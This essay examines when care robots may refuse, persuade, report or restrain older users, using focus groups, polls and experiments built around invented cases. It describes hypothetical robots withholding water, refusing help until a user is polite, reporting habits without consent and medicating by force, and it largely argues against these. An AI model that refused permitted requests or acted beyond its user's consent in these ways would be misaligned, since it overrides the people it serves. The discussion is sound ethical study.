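The professional caregivers in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, a 2026 study, similarly stressed that caregivers should always be responsible for decisions affecting patients' health. That is sensible if the alternative is a robot, but taken literally it leaves out the patient's own role in those decisions.

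A care home can set rules that protect other residents, such as a ban on smoking in bedrooms. *Designing for Caregiving* (2022) goes further, suggesting that if a diabetic resident asks for a piece of candy, the robot could explain that it has to run the request by the caregiver. The resident at least learns who decides. But if the candy belongs to the resident, the home has little more right to approve it than a hotel has to approve what its guests eat in their rooms.

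Relatives have an even weaker claim, unless the habit harms them. Jenkins and Draper asked their focus groups about Louis, a 75-year-old who plays online poker with his robot's help. His family wants to reprogram the robot to stop him. Some participants said he was in charge of his own money, and some professional carers suspected the children might be protecting their inheritance. Several older participants were more sympathetic to the children, who might have to deal with his debts.

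Jenkins and Draper conclude that a carer's interest in not inheriting debt should outweigh an interest in gambling for fun. If Louis's children would have to pay his debts, he is harming others, and even Mill's principle could allow interference. But in England a dead person's debts are normally paid from the estate, not by the children. A professional carer in one group suggested that the children could tell Louis they would stop looking after him if he refused to change. That would be harsh, but they would be deciding how to spend their own time rather than reprogramming his robot to influence how he spends his.

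### A servant and a coach

Suppose Emma hires a robot as a servant. Later, a hospital prescribes an identical robot as a coach for six weeks, and she accepts it knowing that it will encourage her to drink less. The table shows what each robot may do while she is sober and informed.

| Intervention | Servant | Coach |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | About risks she may not know | Also about her progress |
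| Remind, suggest, persuade | If she asks it to | Until she ends the subject |
| Refuse or block | Only on her own instruction | Only if she specifically agreed, and still agrees |
| Report | Only with her permission, or in an emergency | What she agreed to share with the clinic, or in an emergency |
| Restrain | No | No |

The coach may say much more than the servant, but it needs her specific agreement before its actions go much beyond the servant's. It may coach her only because she accepted it, so the doctor's signature would not be enough if she had turned the robot down. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) quotes a relative as saying that a robot that reminds care-home residents about therapy "should motivate but not decide".

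People disagree about how much authority a coach should have. *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (2020) describes one study in which participants felt a robot should never have the authority to judge patients, and another in which participants welcomed mild social pressure to do their exercises. In a third, people wanted a robot to get patients to do necessary things, such as take medication, and some imagined it using the doctor's voice. The robot could honestly tell Emma what her doctor advised. Imitating the doctor's voice is harder to defend, because Emma might think her doctor had considered tonight's drink and objected to it.

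Many robots would do both jobs, as Marie's does when it fetches water and urges her to walk. Jenkins and Draper noticed that participants changed their view of what the robot was to suit their intuitions about a scenario. A company could do this too, selling the robot as a servant and calling it a coach when it refuses an order. To prevent this, Marie could agree to a role for each task. If she accepts coaching about her leg and service for everything else, the robot may suggest a walk but may not withhold her water to make her take one.

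### The poll on Emma and Jack

Open Roboethics Institute's *Results* reports what the public thought about Emma's drink and Jack's junk food, based on 325 responses. More than three quarters of respondents said that a robot owned by the patient should obey at least some of the time, but fewer than half said so when someone else owned it. The pattern was the same for alcohol and food.

Respondents who said the robot should never obey a patient who owned it gave the same answer when someone else owned it. But almost half of those who said it should always obey a patient who owned it switched to "never" for a patient who didn't. When asked directly whether the robot's decision should depend on who owned it, respondents split evenly. So some people apparently relied on ownership in the two cases but rejected it as a principle.

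A random sample of 325 people would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop. The bigger problem is that the sample was not random, since anyone who visited a robotics website could answer. Such readers probably know more about robots and need less care than most people Emma's age. The published results don't give the respondents' ages.

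The wording may also have influenced respondents. The invitation to the poll, Robohub's *Should ownership influence the decision-making of a care robot?* (2015), raised the subject of ownership before anyone answered. It also quoted a response to an earlier poll about self-driving cars: "I bought the car. It should protect me." Respondents then judged the same patient under both kinds of ownership, which may have suggested that their answers should differ.

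More importantly, the scenarios omit what Emma or Jack had agreed to. Respondents may have assumed that a hospital's robot came with a treatment plan and that a patient's own robot didn't. The poll therefore can't show whether they cared about ownership itself or about what they inferred from it.

### Is ownership a good reason?

Owners can usually decide what their property is for. A hospital that lends out a robot for wound care may reasonably decide that it won't run errands. But owning a machine doesn't give the owner authority over the person who uses it. A daughter who pays for her mother's wheelchair can't choose which shops her mother enters, and a landlord who owns the front door can't lock the tenant in. Ownership therefore can't justify having the robot lock a user's cupboard or report on them. It might justify limiting the robot's services, though less easily when the user has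 no other help.

Ownership often goes along with consent, because someone who buys a robot has usually chosen what it does and can get rid of it. But suppose Emma buys a robot and freely joins a six-week programme in which it keeps alcohol from her, while Jack borrows his from a hospital that promised it would bring any food he ordered. If ownership decided whose instructions to follow, Emma's robot would pour her a drink when she asked, and Jack's could refuse to bring him a burger. Under their agreements, Emma's robot should refuse the drink and Jack's should bring the burger. The agreements seem to be the better guide for as long as Emma stands by hers.

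An ownership rule would also be unfair to people with less money. If two people have the same drinking habit and understand it equally well, the one who can afford a robot shouldn't have more freedom to drink than the one who has to borrow one.

Ownership is therefore mostly a proxy for consent and control, and it is becoming less reliable. Emma may own the robot's arm while the manufacturer controls the software that determines what it fetches.

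### The designer's proxy

In *Technology as Moral Proxy*, Millar (2015) rejects the common view that technology is morally neutral and that only its designers and users can do right or wrong. He starts from healthcare, where a moral proxy, often a relative, makes decisions for a patient who can't. A good proxy tries to convey what the patient would want, without adding preferences of their own.

Millar applies this idea to an implanted defibrillator, which shocks the heart when its rhythm becomes dangerous. The device will deliver a potentially lifesaving shock if it is on, but not if it is off. His argument has four steps.

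1. Some moral questions, such as whether to accept resuscitation, are for the patient to answer.
2. A device's setting can answer such a question in practice.
3. The device then acts as a proxy for whoever chose the setting.
4. If someone else chose it without the patient's informed consent, the patient is in a paternalistic relationship with that person.

Millar also gives the example of Steve, whose self-driving car must either hit a child or swerve into a wall and kill him. If engineers have programmed the car always to protect Steve, it acts on their company's behalf. Millar considers this paternalistic even if Steve would have chosen the same setting. He wants designers to let users choose such settings, and to require users to switch them on explicitly so that nobody accepts them unknowingly.

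By this argument, a robot built to be unable to serve alcohol is the maker's proxy in Emma's home, but if she gives it the same rule herself, it acts for her. Emma has a stronger claim to decide than Steve does. She mainly risks her own health, whereas the child's life is also at stake in Steve's case, so it is doubtful that he alone should choose. The robot can also ask Emma what she wants, while the car has no time to consult Steve.

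Users could change a safety setting carelessly, and Millar accepts safeguards against accidents, but he objects to gatekeepers who stand between competent patients and their own devices. In *The Curious Case of the De-ICD*, Pullman and Hodgkinson describe a real patient who asked to have his defibrillator removed. It had saved his life at least twice, and without it he would almost certainly suffer a potentially lethal cardiac event within two years. Although he was competent, the ethics consultation lasted more than eight months. Some delay was reasonable, since someone else had to remove the device and a patient who then dies cannot reverse the decision. Emma only needs to change a setting on her robot, and she can change it back the next day.

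Millar's proposal can't cover every one of the robot's settings, because a user asked 200 questions on the first day would give careless answers. *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making* makes the more manageable claim that hard moral cases require the user's input. Deciding whether a competent adult may have whisky is surely one of those cases.

Even a user who chooses her settings depends on the maker not to change them. Political philosophers say that one party dominates another if it can interfere at will, even if it never does. Maas argues in *Freedom in the Digital Age* that developers can dominate the users of healthcare AI, partly because developers hold so much of the decision-making power. If an overnight update could stop Emma's robot from serving whisky, she would have her evening drink only with the maker's permission. The maker could reduce this power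 by promising not to change such settings without asking her.

### Telling the nurse

If the robot tells Marie's nurse about the missed walks, Marie can still stay in her chair, but she will have to explain herself on the next visit.

There is a good case for treating the robot's report like a human carer's. A home help who saw that Marie never got up would probably mention it. A nurse who believes that Marie is walking may misjudge why her ulcers aren't healing. Some older participants in Jenkins and Draper's groups thought that the robot should share such information with professionals, and one saw no point in having a robot that didn't. On Hooker and Kim's view of notification, the report also doesn't interfere with any of Marie's actions.

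But a robot observes far more than a visitor. If the nurse comes for half an hour a week, she sees about 0.3% of Marie's week, while the robot could record nearly all of it. A home help might also notice the cat on Marie's lap and decide not to mention the leg, or forget about it. A robot could log every occasion, and other people could search the log years later for reasons that Marie never considered. Even if nobody reads it, knowing that it exists may change how she behaves at home. Some older participants called such monitoring "Big Brother-ish", though Sorell and Draper dispute that description.

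A robot can also share information without deciding to report anything. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) simulates a robot that notices a missed dose of medicine. It can alert an offsite care worker immediately, or give the resident more freedom by reminding them again. But the system records every interaction, and the care worker reviews the records several times a week, so a second reminder only delays the disclosure. A designer who wants to protect the resident's privacy has to limit the records as well as the alerts.

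Reporting can have the same effect as blocking. Jenkins and Draper point out that a robot could tell professionals when an informal carer gives an older person alcohol. Suppose Emma's robot won't pour her whisky but her home help will. If the robot reports this and the home help's employer tells her to stop, Emma loses her last way of getting a drink.

These differences justify stricter limits on the robot than on a human carer. If Marie has agreed, the robot could give the nurse a weekly summary of her walking and delete the details. One professional carer suggested that the nurse and Marie look at the record together, which would let Marie explain the pain or the cat. If Marie hasn't agreed, the robot should tell the nurse that it can't share the information. The nurse may guess why, but the robot won't have lied or disclosed what Marie wanted kept private.

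Marie's understanding of the robot's job also matters. Jenkins and Draper think its safety role should come before companionship, but they recognise that she may stop trusting a companion that passes information to her care team. If safety comes first, someone has to tell her so before she starts confiding in the robot. An emergency is different, because if Emma is unconscious, calling an ambulance does not overrule any decision she is making.

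### When the payer has other interests

*Who Owns The Robot?* (Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues, 2025) reports on three workshops in which 22 people discussed robotic wellbeing coaches. Participants in a group of four humanities researchers said they wouldn't use such a robot if their employer had access to the data. They expected to feel watched and worried that they would have to "perform a type of wellness". They thought a healthcare provider might be different. A conversation among four academics can't show how common these worries are, but people who fear the consequences of a bad record do have a reason to look healthy to the robot, which makes the record less useful for their care.

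Like Emma's doctor, an insurer may want to keep her out of hospital, since that could save it money. But it pays for her treatment and not for her lost pleasure, so it has no financial reason to consider whether tonight is her birthday. A company that pays her a pension for life would save money if she died sooner. If either company programmed the robot for its own benefit, the robot could still override Emma, but the company wouldn't be acting paternalistically.

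Insurers already use data from a much simpler machine to decide whether to keep covering it. People with sleep apnoea, whose breathing repeatedly stops at night, often use a CPAP machine, which blows air through a mask to keep the airway open. Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people, first covers the machine for a 12-week trial. To keep that coverage, patients generally have to use it for at least four hours a night on 70% of the nights in a 30-day period, as recorded by the machine. Medicare has a fair reason not to pay for unused machines, but a patient who finds the mask unbearable can lose coverage because of a record that could also have helped a doctor find a better mask. If an insurer tied coverage of Jack's robot to his diet in the same way, he could lose the arm that feeds him after one month of eating badly.

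The maker's interests could make the robot stricter or more lenient. A company that fears lawsuits may program the robot to refuse every order for alcohol, while one that depends on monthly subscriptions may program it to avoid mentioning Emma's liver in case she cancels. Neither policy is based on what she wants or what is good for her.

Emma should therefore be able to ask the robot who told it to raise the subject and who will see her answer. If it says her insurer asked for the reminder, she can still take the advice, but she will know to check it with her doctor.

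## What do older people, carers and the public accept?

Most of the arguments so far come from philosophers, lawyers and engineers. Researchers have also asked the people who might live or work with care robots, usually by having them discuss invented cases. These people generally welcome reminders and dislike force, but they disagree about measures between the two, and some give answers that are hard to reconcile.

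### The focus groups on Marie

Bedaf and colleagues held 21 focus groups about Marie, nine in France and six each in the Netherlands and the UK. The 122 participants were 55 older people, 30 informal carers, such as relatives and neighbours, and 37 professional carers. A facilitator explained Marie's situation and asked participants for their thoughts. Participants did not fill in a questionnaire, so the study shows what reasons people gave but not how many held each view.

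Most of the older participants said that the user should stay in control of her own life. They accepted that older people sometimes make bad decisions, but several insisted that a robot shouldn't override a decision just because other people disapprove of it. One objected to people past a certain age having to put up with nagging. Carers mostly agreed, but informal carers gave less weight to the decisions of people with cognitive impairments, and some professionals wanted the robot to go against the user's wishes when her safety was at stake.

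Some informal carers expected older people to resist the technology. One thought their father would tell someone to switch the robot off. The older participants were less reluctant than the carers predicted, which is a good reason to ask older people directly. But most of these older participants had already taken part in the project developing the robot, so they may have been unusually open to it. The 21 older people in Birmingham had seen only a short video of the robot and held similar views. This makes the possible bias less of a concern, though they too had volunteered to talk about robots.

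### Reminders and pressure

All three groups found reminders useful, especially for medication, but they complained about repetition, mechanical voices and bad timing. One older person imagined the robot standing beside the chair during a thrilling film and insisting on a walk. An informal carer suggested that the robot wait until Marie's leg had been down for about 40 minutes and then remind her gently, without repeating itself like a car's seat-belt warning.

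Pressing Marie to walk was more controversial. A British participant who had spent four months in a chair wanted the robot to be more forthright, because it takes a lot of persuasion to get up when you know it will hurt. Another pointed out that the robot wouldn't know whether Marie was having a bad day, was in more pain than usual or had a hangover. Some professionals thought that switching off her television would only make her resent exercise, much as reactance theory predicts.

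*Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2016) analysed the whole study, in which the groups discussed Marie's scenario and three others. Participants had few objections to reminders about prescribed medicine. They were much more divided about using a robot to prevent smoking, drinking, inactivity and poor diet, because they doubted that it should limit people's liberty to risk their own health. This suggests that people would object less to a robot that reminds Marie about her antibiotics than to one that discourages Emma from drinking whisky.

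But the groups found no clear line between treatment and general health advice. Walking is part of the treatment for Marie's ulcers, but doctors also recommend it to nearly everyone. Jack's doctor prescribed his diet after a stroke but would probably have recommended it before. If a robot may press people only about treatment, someone would still need to decide whether Marie's walking and Jack's diet count as treatment.

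Participants trusted people more than robots to do the persuading, though some of the human methods they suggested are hard to defend. In one scenario, 89-year-old Frank has only one friend to talk to about fishing. His daughter wants the robot to introduce him to an online fishing forum, but he says he is too old to make new friends. One older participant would show him a little of the forum and back off if he didn't like it. Another participant would pretend to have opened it by pressing the wrong button, which would be a trick even if Frank ended up enjoying the forum.

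Professional carers tended to talk about negotiation, but this could be one-sided. Louis, the poker player, often falls and doesn't want his robot to report it. One professional would tell him that carers could no longer support him at home unless he accepted the alerts. The carers may have good reasons for refusing responsibility for someone who could lie injured for hours, but Louis can hardly say no to the alerts if staying at home depends on it.

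Draper and Sorell conclude that a persuasive robot may be better than a persistent one, because a machine that never tires can wear people down. They also warn against coaxing people with "let's do it together". Marie's robot does something like this when it suggests that she walk with it to the window. If she stays put because she is afraid of falling, and she can lean on the robot, its company helps. If she stays put because walking hurts, it doesn't, and the robot is treating her like a child who only needs encouragement.

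### Does accepting the robot mean cooperating with it?

Some of the people who wanted the user to stay in control also thought that Marie should do as the robot suggested. A Dutch participant said that someone who has chosen to have the robot must accept what it does. A French participant compared ignoring it to seeing a doctor and then not taking the medicine.

The two views are compatible if Marie freely agreed to let the robot coach her. Nothing in the scenario indicates that she did, but participants assumed it, and one explicitly assumed that nobody had forced the robot on her. Their answers therefore don't show that people would accept the same coaching for someone who hadn't consented.

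Several participants would go further and give the robot to somebody else if the user ignored its advice. This is reasonable if the robot only coaches, since a public authority with ten robots and a hundred applicants should probably not leave one with a person who never follows its advice. But Marie would also lose her water and her antibiotic reminders. A patient who doesn't take one prescription can usually still get treatment for something else, so the comparison with a doctor supports letting her keep the robot.

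One informal carer imagined people signing an agreement to have the robot instead of moving into a care home. Signing would be weak evidence that they wanted a coach, because they might sign only to avoid the care home, much as Emma accepted a no-alcohol rule to get her meals.

Draper and Sorell think it is reasonable to hold users to an agreement, but they also want the provider to explain what the robot can do, ask which functions would be useful and tell the person how to refuse or withdraw cooperation. They suggest a trial period with the robot and perhaps another without it, so that the person finds out what losing it would be like. If she then often ignored the agreement, the provider would discuss the record with her before deciding whether to remove the robot. They might find that the problem was the agreement itself. For example, Marie might have agreed to walk several times a day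 before she knew how much it would hurt.

Another reason for a robot to resist some orders, according to professional carers, is that too much help can make people less able to help themselves. They described clients who say the carer should do the task for them because they pay for care. Bedaf and colleagues worry that an obedient robot could become a "wedge", widening the gap between what a person can do and what she needs to do to live alone. But they conclude that potential users may prefer to put autonomy first, which would make it unacceptable to program a robot to resist commands.

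### Water, poker and politeness

A robot could try to get Marie walking by refusing to fetch her water. Some older participants in Birmingham feared that she would stay in her chair and become dehydrated. Informal carers worried that she might be unable to get up at all. Bedaf and colleagues accept that the robot would eventually have to fetch the water.

If so, the refusal works only until Marie discovers this. After that she can wait for the robot to give in, and the refusal only makes her thirsty. Here concern for her safety is a reason to obey her, although people more often cite safety as a reason to overrule someone.

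Participants were more willing to accept a restriction that left the person another way to do the same thing. Some thought it acceptable to stop Louis's robot from opening poker sites, because he could gamble in other ways. Some also accepted his family's decision to replace his walking sticks with a frame, because he could still get around. They did not discuss Emma, but the same reasoning would make a refusal easier to accept if she could get her whisky another way.

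The scenario closest to a refusal meant to change a habit is about Nina, a 70-year-old who has become irritable since a stroke. Two cleaners have refused to keep working for her, and her daughter dreads visiting. When Nina speaks sharply, her robot withholds help until she says please and thank you. Participants generally disapproved of attempts to change what someone is like, particularly in Nina's case. One called it "dreadful" to program a machine not to help her.

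Nina's rudeness hurts other people, so the case for interfering with it is stronger than for a habit that mainly harms the person herself. If people still dislike a robot that refuses to help Nina, they might dislike one that refuses Emma a drink even more. But this is a guess, because they may also think liver damage is a better reason to refuse than rudeness.

### When someone falls

Falls were the clearest exception to the user's control. Louis falls about once a week and can usually get up with the robot's help. After a recent fall, he lay on the floor for several hours, couldn't reach the toilet and developed a bladder infection, and his daughters-in-law had to look after him for days. They want the robot to alert them as soon as he falls, but he doesn't want them rushing round every time.

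In every group, the predominant feeling was that the robot should call for help after a fall even if the user, Louis, didn't want it to. The most common compromise was to give him time to get up first. One professional suggested an alarm if he had been in the same spot for ten minutes. Louis could have some choice over how long the robot waited and whom it called, but he could not switch the alert off.

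Participants were less strict on this point than some of the philosophical tests. Shiffrin's account would count the alert as an override, but many participants found it wrong for a robot carer to be there and do nothing. Louis's relatives also had to deal with the consequences, so his case is not only about his own good.

Draper and Sorell conclude that safety may matter more than they had assumed when they proposed their framework of six values. Otherwise, they say, participants tended to put autonomy first, as the framework does. The study's design weakens this agreement as evidence for the framework, because Draper and Sorell wrote the scenarios to bring those six values into conflict and then searched the transcripts for the same values. They acknowledge that their choice of scenarios almost certainly biased the results.

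Support for fall alerts doesn't easily extend to alerts about harmful habits. If Louis has been on the floor for ten minutes, he probably can't get up. Emma's drinking gives no similar sign that someone needs to step in, and she can ask for help on any day. The participants' reasoning would support the robot calling an ambulance if she were unconscious, but not reporting each glass to her doctor.

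### Therapy in a Swiss nursing home

*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* reports on interviews and two focus groups at one Swiss nursing home. The 23 participants were five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. They discussed a robot that would remind residents about therapy sessions and accompany them to the therapy room.

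One relative said that when a resident refuses to go, the robot "should motivate but not decide". Every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate the resident before accepting the refusal, and one therapist said that staff try at least twice. All the groups agreed that the resident's decision should prevail. But caregivers and therapists wanted the robot to notify them of a refusal so that they could step in, which might mean that the resident has to refuse again, this time to a therapist.

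The caregivers put safety first when a resident wanted to return from therapy alone. One resident was reluctant to tell a robot where to go, and another didn't want to burden it. A caregiver replied, in effect, that some residents can't judge the danger, could have an accident and might be hard to find afterwards. This is a good reason to accompany those residents, but not to stop others who understand the risk from going alone. The paper recommends that the robot negotiate with the resident, accept the decision and then notify the staff.

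Participants mentioned competence most often, followed by individuality, trust and safety. Autonomy ranked much lower, but this doesn't mean they considered it unimportant. The number of mentions partly depends on the task the researchers chose, since safety was relevant throughout the walk, while autonomy came up mostly when a resident refused therapy.

People's jobs may also influence how much priority they give safety. The paper describes an earlier study by Kim and colleagues about using images to detect falls in a bathroom. Caregivers considered observation necessary for their duties, even if it meant some loss of dignity for the older person, while medical staff were more concerned with respecting the person's request to stop filming.

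### A nurse who uses force

Psychologists have tested reactions to a much more severe intervention in larger samples. For *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues wrote a short story set in 2035 about a patient who refuses to take medicine. The supervising doctor has ordered a nurse to make sure the patient takes it, because the patient might be in danger without it, but the nurse has information suggesting that the medicine isn't absolutely necessary.

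An anthropologist read a story to 30 people aged 69 to 97 in nine Finnish residential homes. In the version they heard, a robot nurse medicates a patient by force. Most reacted with aversion, fear or discomfort, and many were so troubled by the patient's loss of control that they forgot the nurse was a robot. Some thought a human nurse would be worse, because she would know what she was doing, while others said they could at least ask her for her reasons. About two thirds held the doctor or the robot's programmer responsible, and many were adamant that the robot itself was not responsible.

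In four experiments, each participant read one version of the story. The nurse was either human or a robot, and either medicated the patient by force or disobeyed the doctor and left the patient alone. Participants rated the action on ten items, such as whether it was morally right or inhumane. The average of these items runs from 1 (least approval) to 7 (most approval). The table shows how much more participants approved of forced medication by the human nurse than by the robot.

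| Participants | What else the researchers varied | Gap in approval |
|---|---|---|
| 135 at a library in Espoo | Nothing | 0.97 |
| 981 online | Whether the nurse was competent | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if not |
| 267 at a library in Helsinki | Whether the patient was alive the next day | 0.56 if alive, 0.70 if dead |
| 500 online | Whether the doctor was human or an AI | Reported as 1.44, probably about 0.7 |

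The last figure, 1.44, needs correcting. If it were an ordinary difference between two averages, the test result published with it would mean the ratings were about twice as spread out as in the other experiments. More likely, it adds the gap under a human doctor to the gap under an AI doctor. The abstract's total of 2,150 participants also looks wrong. The four samples add up to 1,883, which is 267 fewer, so the Helsinki sample may have been counted twice.

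Neither problem changes the main result. In all four experiments, people disapproved of force more when a robot used it than when a human did. When the nurse left the patient alone, they generally rated the robot and the human about equally. The extra disapproval of robots was fairly small, accounting for 2% to 6% of the variation in ratings once the other factors were set aside. The use of force accounted for 3% to 17%.

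The gap remained when the robot was competent, when the patient survived and when the doctor was also a machine. People did rate incompetent nurses lower, and they rated every decision lower if the patient died the next day, although the story didn't say the nurse had caused the death.

Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people prefer robots that can disobey orders for the sake of principles such as autonomy, but their experiments support a narrower claim. The nurse in the experiments had reason to think the patient could do without the medicine, so respecting the refusal seemed to carry little risk. People might react differently to a robot that let a patient go without a drug they plainly needed.

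One result also suggests that participants cared about more than respect for autonomy. When the human nurse was incompetent, they rated her carrying out the doctor's order by force 0.35 points higher than her disobeying it, even though the patient's refusal was the same in both versions. Participants apparently didn't trust a bad nurse to decide when to ignore a doctor. When the robot was incompetent, they showed no such preference.

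### What people's opinions can settle

These studies help designers find reasons they might have missed. A programmer who wants Marie to walk may not think of dehydration, hangovers or the end of a film. The studies also help predict which robots people would switch off. A maker has to decide how a robot will behave before its owner has said anything, so the majority's view is a sensible guide to the initial settings, as long as the owner can change them.

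A majority can't consent on Emma's behalf, and her own answer matters more than an average of other people's. Even if most people approved of a robot that kept whisky from her, she would be the one going without it. Mill proposed his harm principle partly to protect people from such majorities. If most people disapproved of such a robot, that wouldn't show that it should bring her the drink when she had freely asked it not to.

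Even her own acceptance can be misleading if she has little choice. A few of the Finnish residents who needed the most care reacted less strongly to the forced medication and supposed they would get used to anything. A robot maker who surveyed only people like them could mistake resignation for approval.

The robots in these studies were also largely imaginary. Bedaf and colleagues found that participants expected the robot to read situations about as well as a human carer. Accepting reminders from a robot that tactful doesn't mean accepting them from one that talks over the evening news. The Finnish interviews and the focus groups on Marie took place before ElliQ went on sale, and people who have lived with a talking robot for a year may have become more comfortable with its advice or more tired of it.

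Forced medication is even less like an ordinary evening at Emma's house. It belongs with restraint at the severe end of the nine interventions. The nurse does something to the patient's body once, on a doctor's orders, whereas Emma's robot would withhold something she asks for every night. Laakasuo and colleagues cite research by Vanderelst and Willems in which people's judgements of a care robot varied with what it did, from repeating a request to giving medicine by force. So we can't infer from people's disapproval of force how much they would disapprove of a refusal.

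A better experiment would use Emma's case and could vary whether she has another way to get the drink, whether she agreed to a limit beforehand and whether she still stands by that limit. The public poll on Emma and Jack varied who owned the robot but none of these.

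## How should a robot answer a request for something harmful?

The designers of Emma's robot have to program some response before she first asks it for a whisky, and surveys can't settle what that response should be. The robot could follow a procedure based on the arguments about override, capacity, consent and persuasion, although some philosophers would reject parts of it.

### Eight steps

When someone asks for a thing that may harm them, the robot could take these steps in order.

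1. Check for immediate danger and for harm to others. Jack may be choking, or a smoker may want her lighter while her husband is using oxygen. In the first case there is no time to talk, and in the second the decision isn't hers alone.
2. Check for doubt about capacity. If there are strong signs that the person can't make this decision now, the robot holds the order, explains why and calls a human who can talk to them. It judges capacity too poorly to settle the question itself.
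3. Look up any prior agreement. The person may have set a limit or accepted coaching, and their own decision has more authority than a doctor's advice or a maker's default.
4. State the concern once, truthfully and with its reason. The person may not know about the risk, or may have ordered the wrong thing.
5. Offer an alternative. Some people will prefer it, and the others can turn it down in a word.
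6. Comply, or decline in a way that leaves the person another route. If they have no other route, declining makes the decision for them.
7. Limit repeats. Once the person has answered, the robot drops the subject until something relevant changes, because repetition puts pressure on them without informing them.
8. Tell the person what it will report and to whom. It does this before it sends anything, so that they can object or explain.

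In the fourth step, "once" means once for each new piece of information. A new prescription or a worse blood test would justify warning Emma again, but the robot should not repeat the warning just because it is a new evening.

The second step works only if somebody answers the call. If nobody does, holding Emma's order at eleven at night amounts to refusing it. The robot's provider therefore needs a person on duty and a limit on how long the robot may wait. Emma could also choose, while sober, what should happen if nobody picks up.

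In the sixth step, the robot may decline if its provider never offered the service and the person has another practical way to get what they asked for, as long as the robot tells them so. If the robot is supposed to fetch whatever Emma asks for and nobody else can, it should bring the glass.

### Three requests with one fact changed

Emma is sober and orders a whisky for the first time since her doctor told her to stop drinking. She is in no immediate danger, nobody else is at risk, and she hasn't agreed to any limit. The robot tells her that her doctor expects drinking to make her condition worse, and offers her a smaller glass. She says no, so it brings the whisky. When she orders a second one, it doesn't repeat the warning, and it tells her that it won't report either drink.

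Now suppose Emma is already drunk. She has had six glasses since lunch and can't repeat what the robot just told her. At the second step, the robot now puts the order on hold and calls the person on duty. If that person finds she can still decide, the robot brings the drink. If she can't, the whisky can probably wait until morning, though the person on duty should first ask whether she is physically dependent on alcohol. If she stops responding, she is in immediate danger and the robot calls an ambulance.

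Jack orders a burger and chips. His speech has been slow since the stroke, but he answers sensibly, so the robot has no good reason to doubt his capacity. It tells him how the meal fits the diet his doctor recommended, offers grilled chicken, and brings the burger when he says he still wants it.

If Jack had asked for the diet himself, the third step would change what happens. Suppose he told the robot last week to keep him off fried food for a month, and to make him wait half an hour if he changed his mind. The robot reminds him of this and offers him something else to eat right away so he isn't left hungry. If he still wants the burger after half an hour, he gets it. The robot can make him wait because he chose the delay, but it couldn't do so on his doctor's advice alone.

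Suppose Marie asks the robot for a bottle of water. The robot could mention her nurse's advice to walk to the kitchen with the robot. If she says no, it fetches the water and doesn't suggest the walk again when she asks for another bottle. It also tells her that her nurse won't see a record of her walks unless Marie agrees.

If Marie seems to have had no water all day, the robot should bring the bottle at once and leave out the walk. She may have gone to the kitchen without the robot, so it should also ask whether she has had anything to drink. Dehydration can confuse older people, so if her answers make no sense, the robot should call someone even though she has her water.

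### Where a Kantian and a utilitarian would object

The table marks the steps that a strict Kantian and an act utilitarian would dispute.

| Step | Strict Kantian | Act utilitarian |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Danger | Accepts | Disputes the priority of immediate harm over equally serious slow harm |
| 2. Capacity | Accepts | Disputes, because capacity is only a clue to what will turn out well |
| 3. Agreement | May dispute a delay, because people can release themselves from their own instructions | Disputes, unless keeping the agreement does more good today |
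| 4. Concern | Accepts | Disputes both "once" and "truthfully" |
| 5. Alternative | Accepts | Accepts |
| 6. Comply or decline | Disputes serving the glass that makes Emma drunk | Disputes, because only the expected results matter |
| 7. Repeats | Accepts | Disputes any fixed limit |
| 8. Reports | Accepts | Disputes, if a secret report would do more good |

The act utilitarian disputes nearly every step because each is a rule, and following any rule sometimes gives a worse result than breaking it. But a utilitarian who writes software for thousands of robots has reason to accept most of these rules anyway, as with the rule against lying.

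The Kantian's main objection is narrower. A strict Kantian might let the robot bring Emma her first glass, but not the one that would cloud her mind. However, if she can't get that glass any other way, the robot's refusal enforces a duty she owes herself, which on Kant's view nobody else may enforce.

### Objecting twice and then obeying

The public poll on Emma and Jack also drew hundreds of comments. Robohub sorts the respondents into those who put personal autonomy first, those who put benefits to society first and those who wanted a compromise. One respondent who wanted a compromise proposed a robot that would "reject once, twice, whatever", with some caring words, and then obey.

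This robot is easy to program, and its owner always makes the final decision. But its refusals give her no new information. If it refused Emma twice every evening, or 730 times a year, she would soon learn to ask three times. Its caring words could also become manipulative if it chose them for their effect on her. It would obey her third request even when she was too drunk to understand it. One honest warning, followed by a check that she is able to make the decision, would help her more and annoy her less.

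Another respondent wanted the patient and the doctor to go through the programming together, which would be a good way to reach a prior agreement. A third wanted the robot to make occasional mistakes, as people do. That would be a poor trait in a carer, because Emma would never know whether her robot was going to bring her drink.

Draper and Sorell want the robot to respect autonomy in how it talks to people. They think persuasion should start from the other person's reasons, so Marie's robot should ask what puts her off walking before it offers to go with her. If walking hurts, she may need to talk to her nurse about pain relief. If she only wants to finish a television programme, the robot can suggest a later time. One Dutch carer in their study wanted people to be able to shift the schedule in this way.

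For the last step, Draper and Sorell also suggest that the person should normally be able to veto sharing data with particular people or groups, so Marie could let her nurse see the record but not her relatives. They also consider letting her pause the monitoring for short, clearly defined periods when she wants privacy. A carer who treated her badly could pressure her into pausing it, and they leave open whether that danger outweighs the gain in privacy. A log that showed when the monitoring was off, but not what happened during that time, might help protect her from mistreatment while preserving her privacy.

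### Disobeying like a guide dog

A guide dog learns to disobey some commands. If its blind handler tells it to go forward while a car is coming, it stays where it is. Trainers call this intelligent disobedience. *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics* (Mirsky and Stone, 2021) applies the idea to robots and divides it into five stages. The stages might look like this at a street crossing.

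1. Identify global objectives. The handler wants to get around safely.
2. Identify local objectives, which depend on the time and place. She wants to reach the bakery.
3. Recognise the plan. She means to cross here and now.
4. Check for consistency. A car is coming, so this plan won't get her safely to the bakery.
5. Mediate. The robot stops, explains the problem and suggests another crossing.

A robot might disobey an instruction even when no danger is involved. One of Mirsky and Stone's examples is an intelligent cane that directs its user around a blocked route. It goes against the user's instruction, but only to get them where they want to go.

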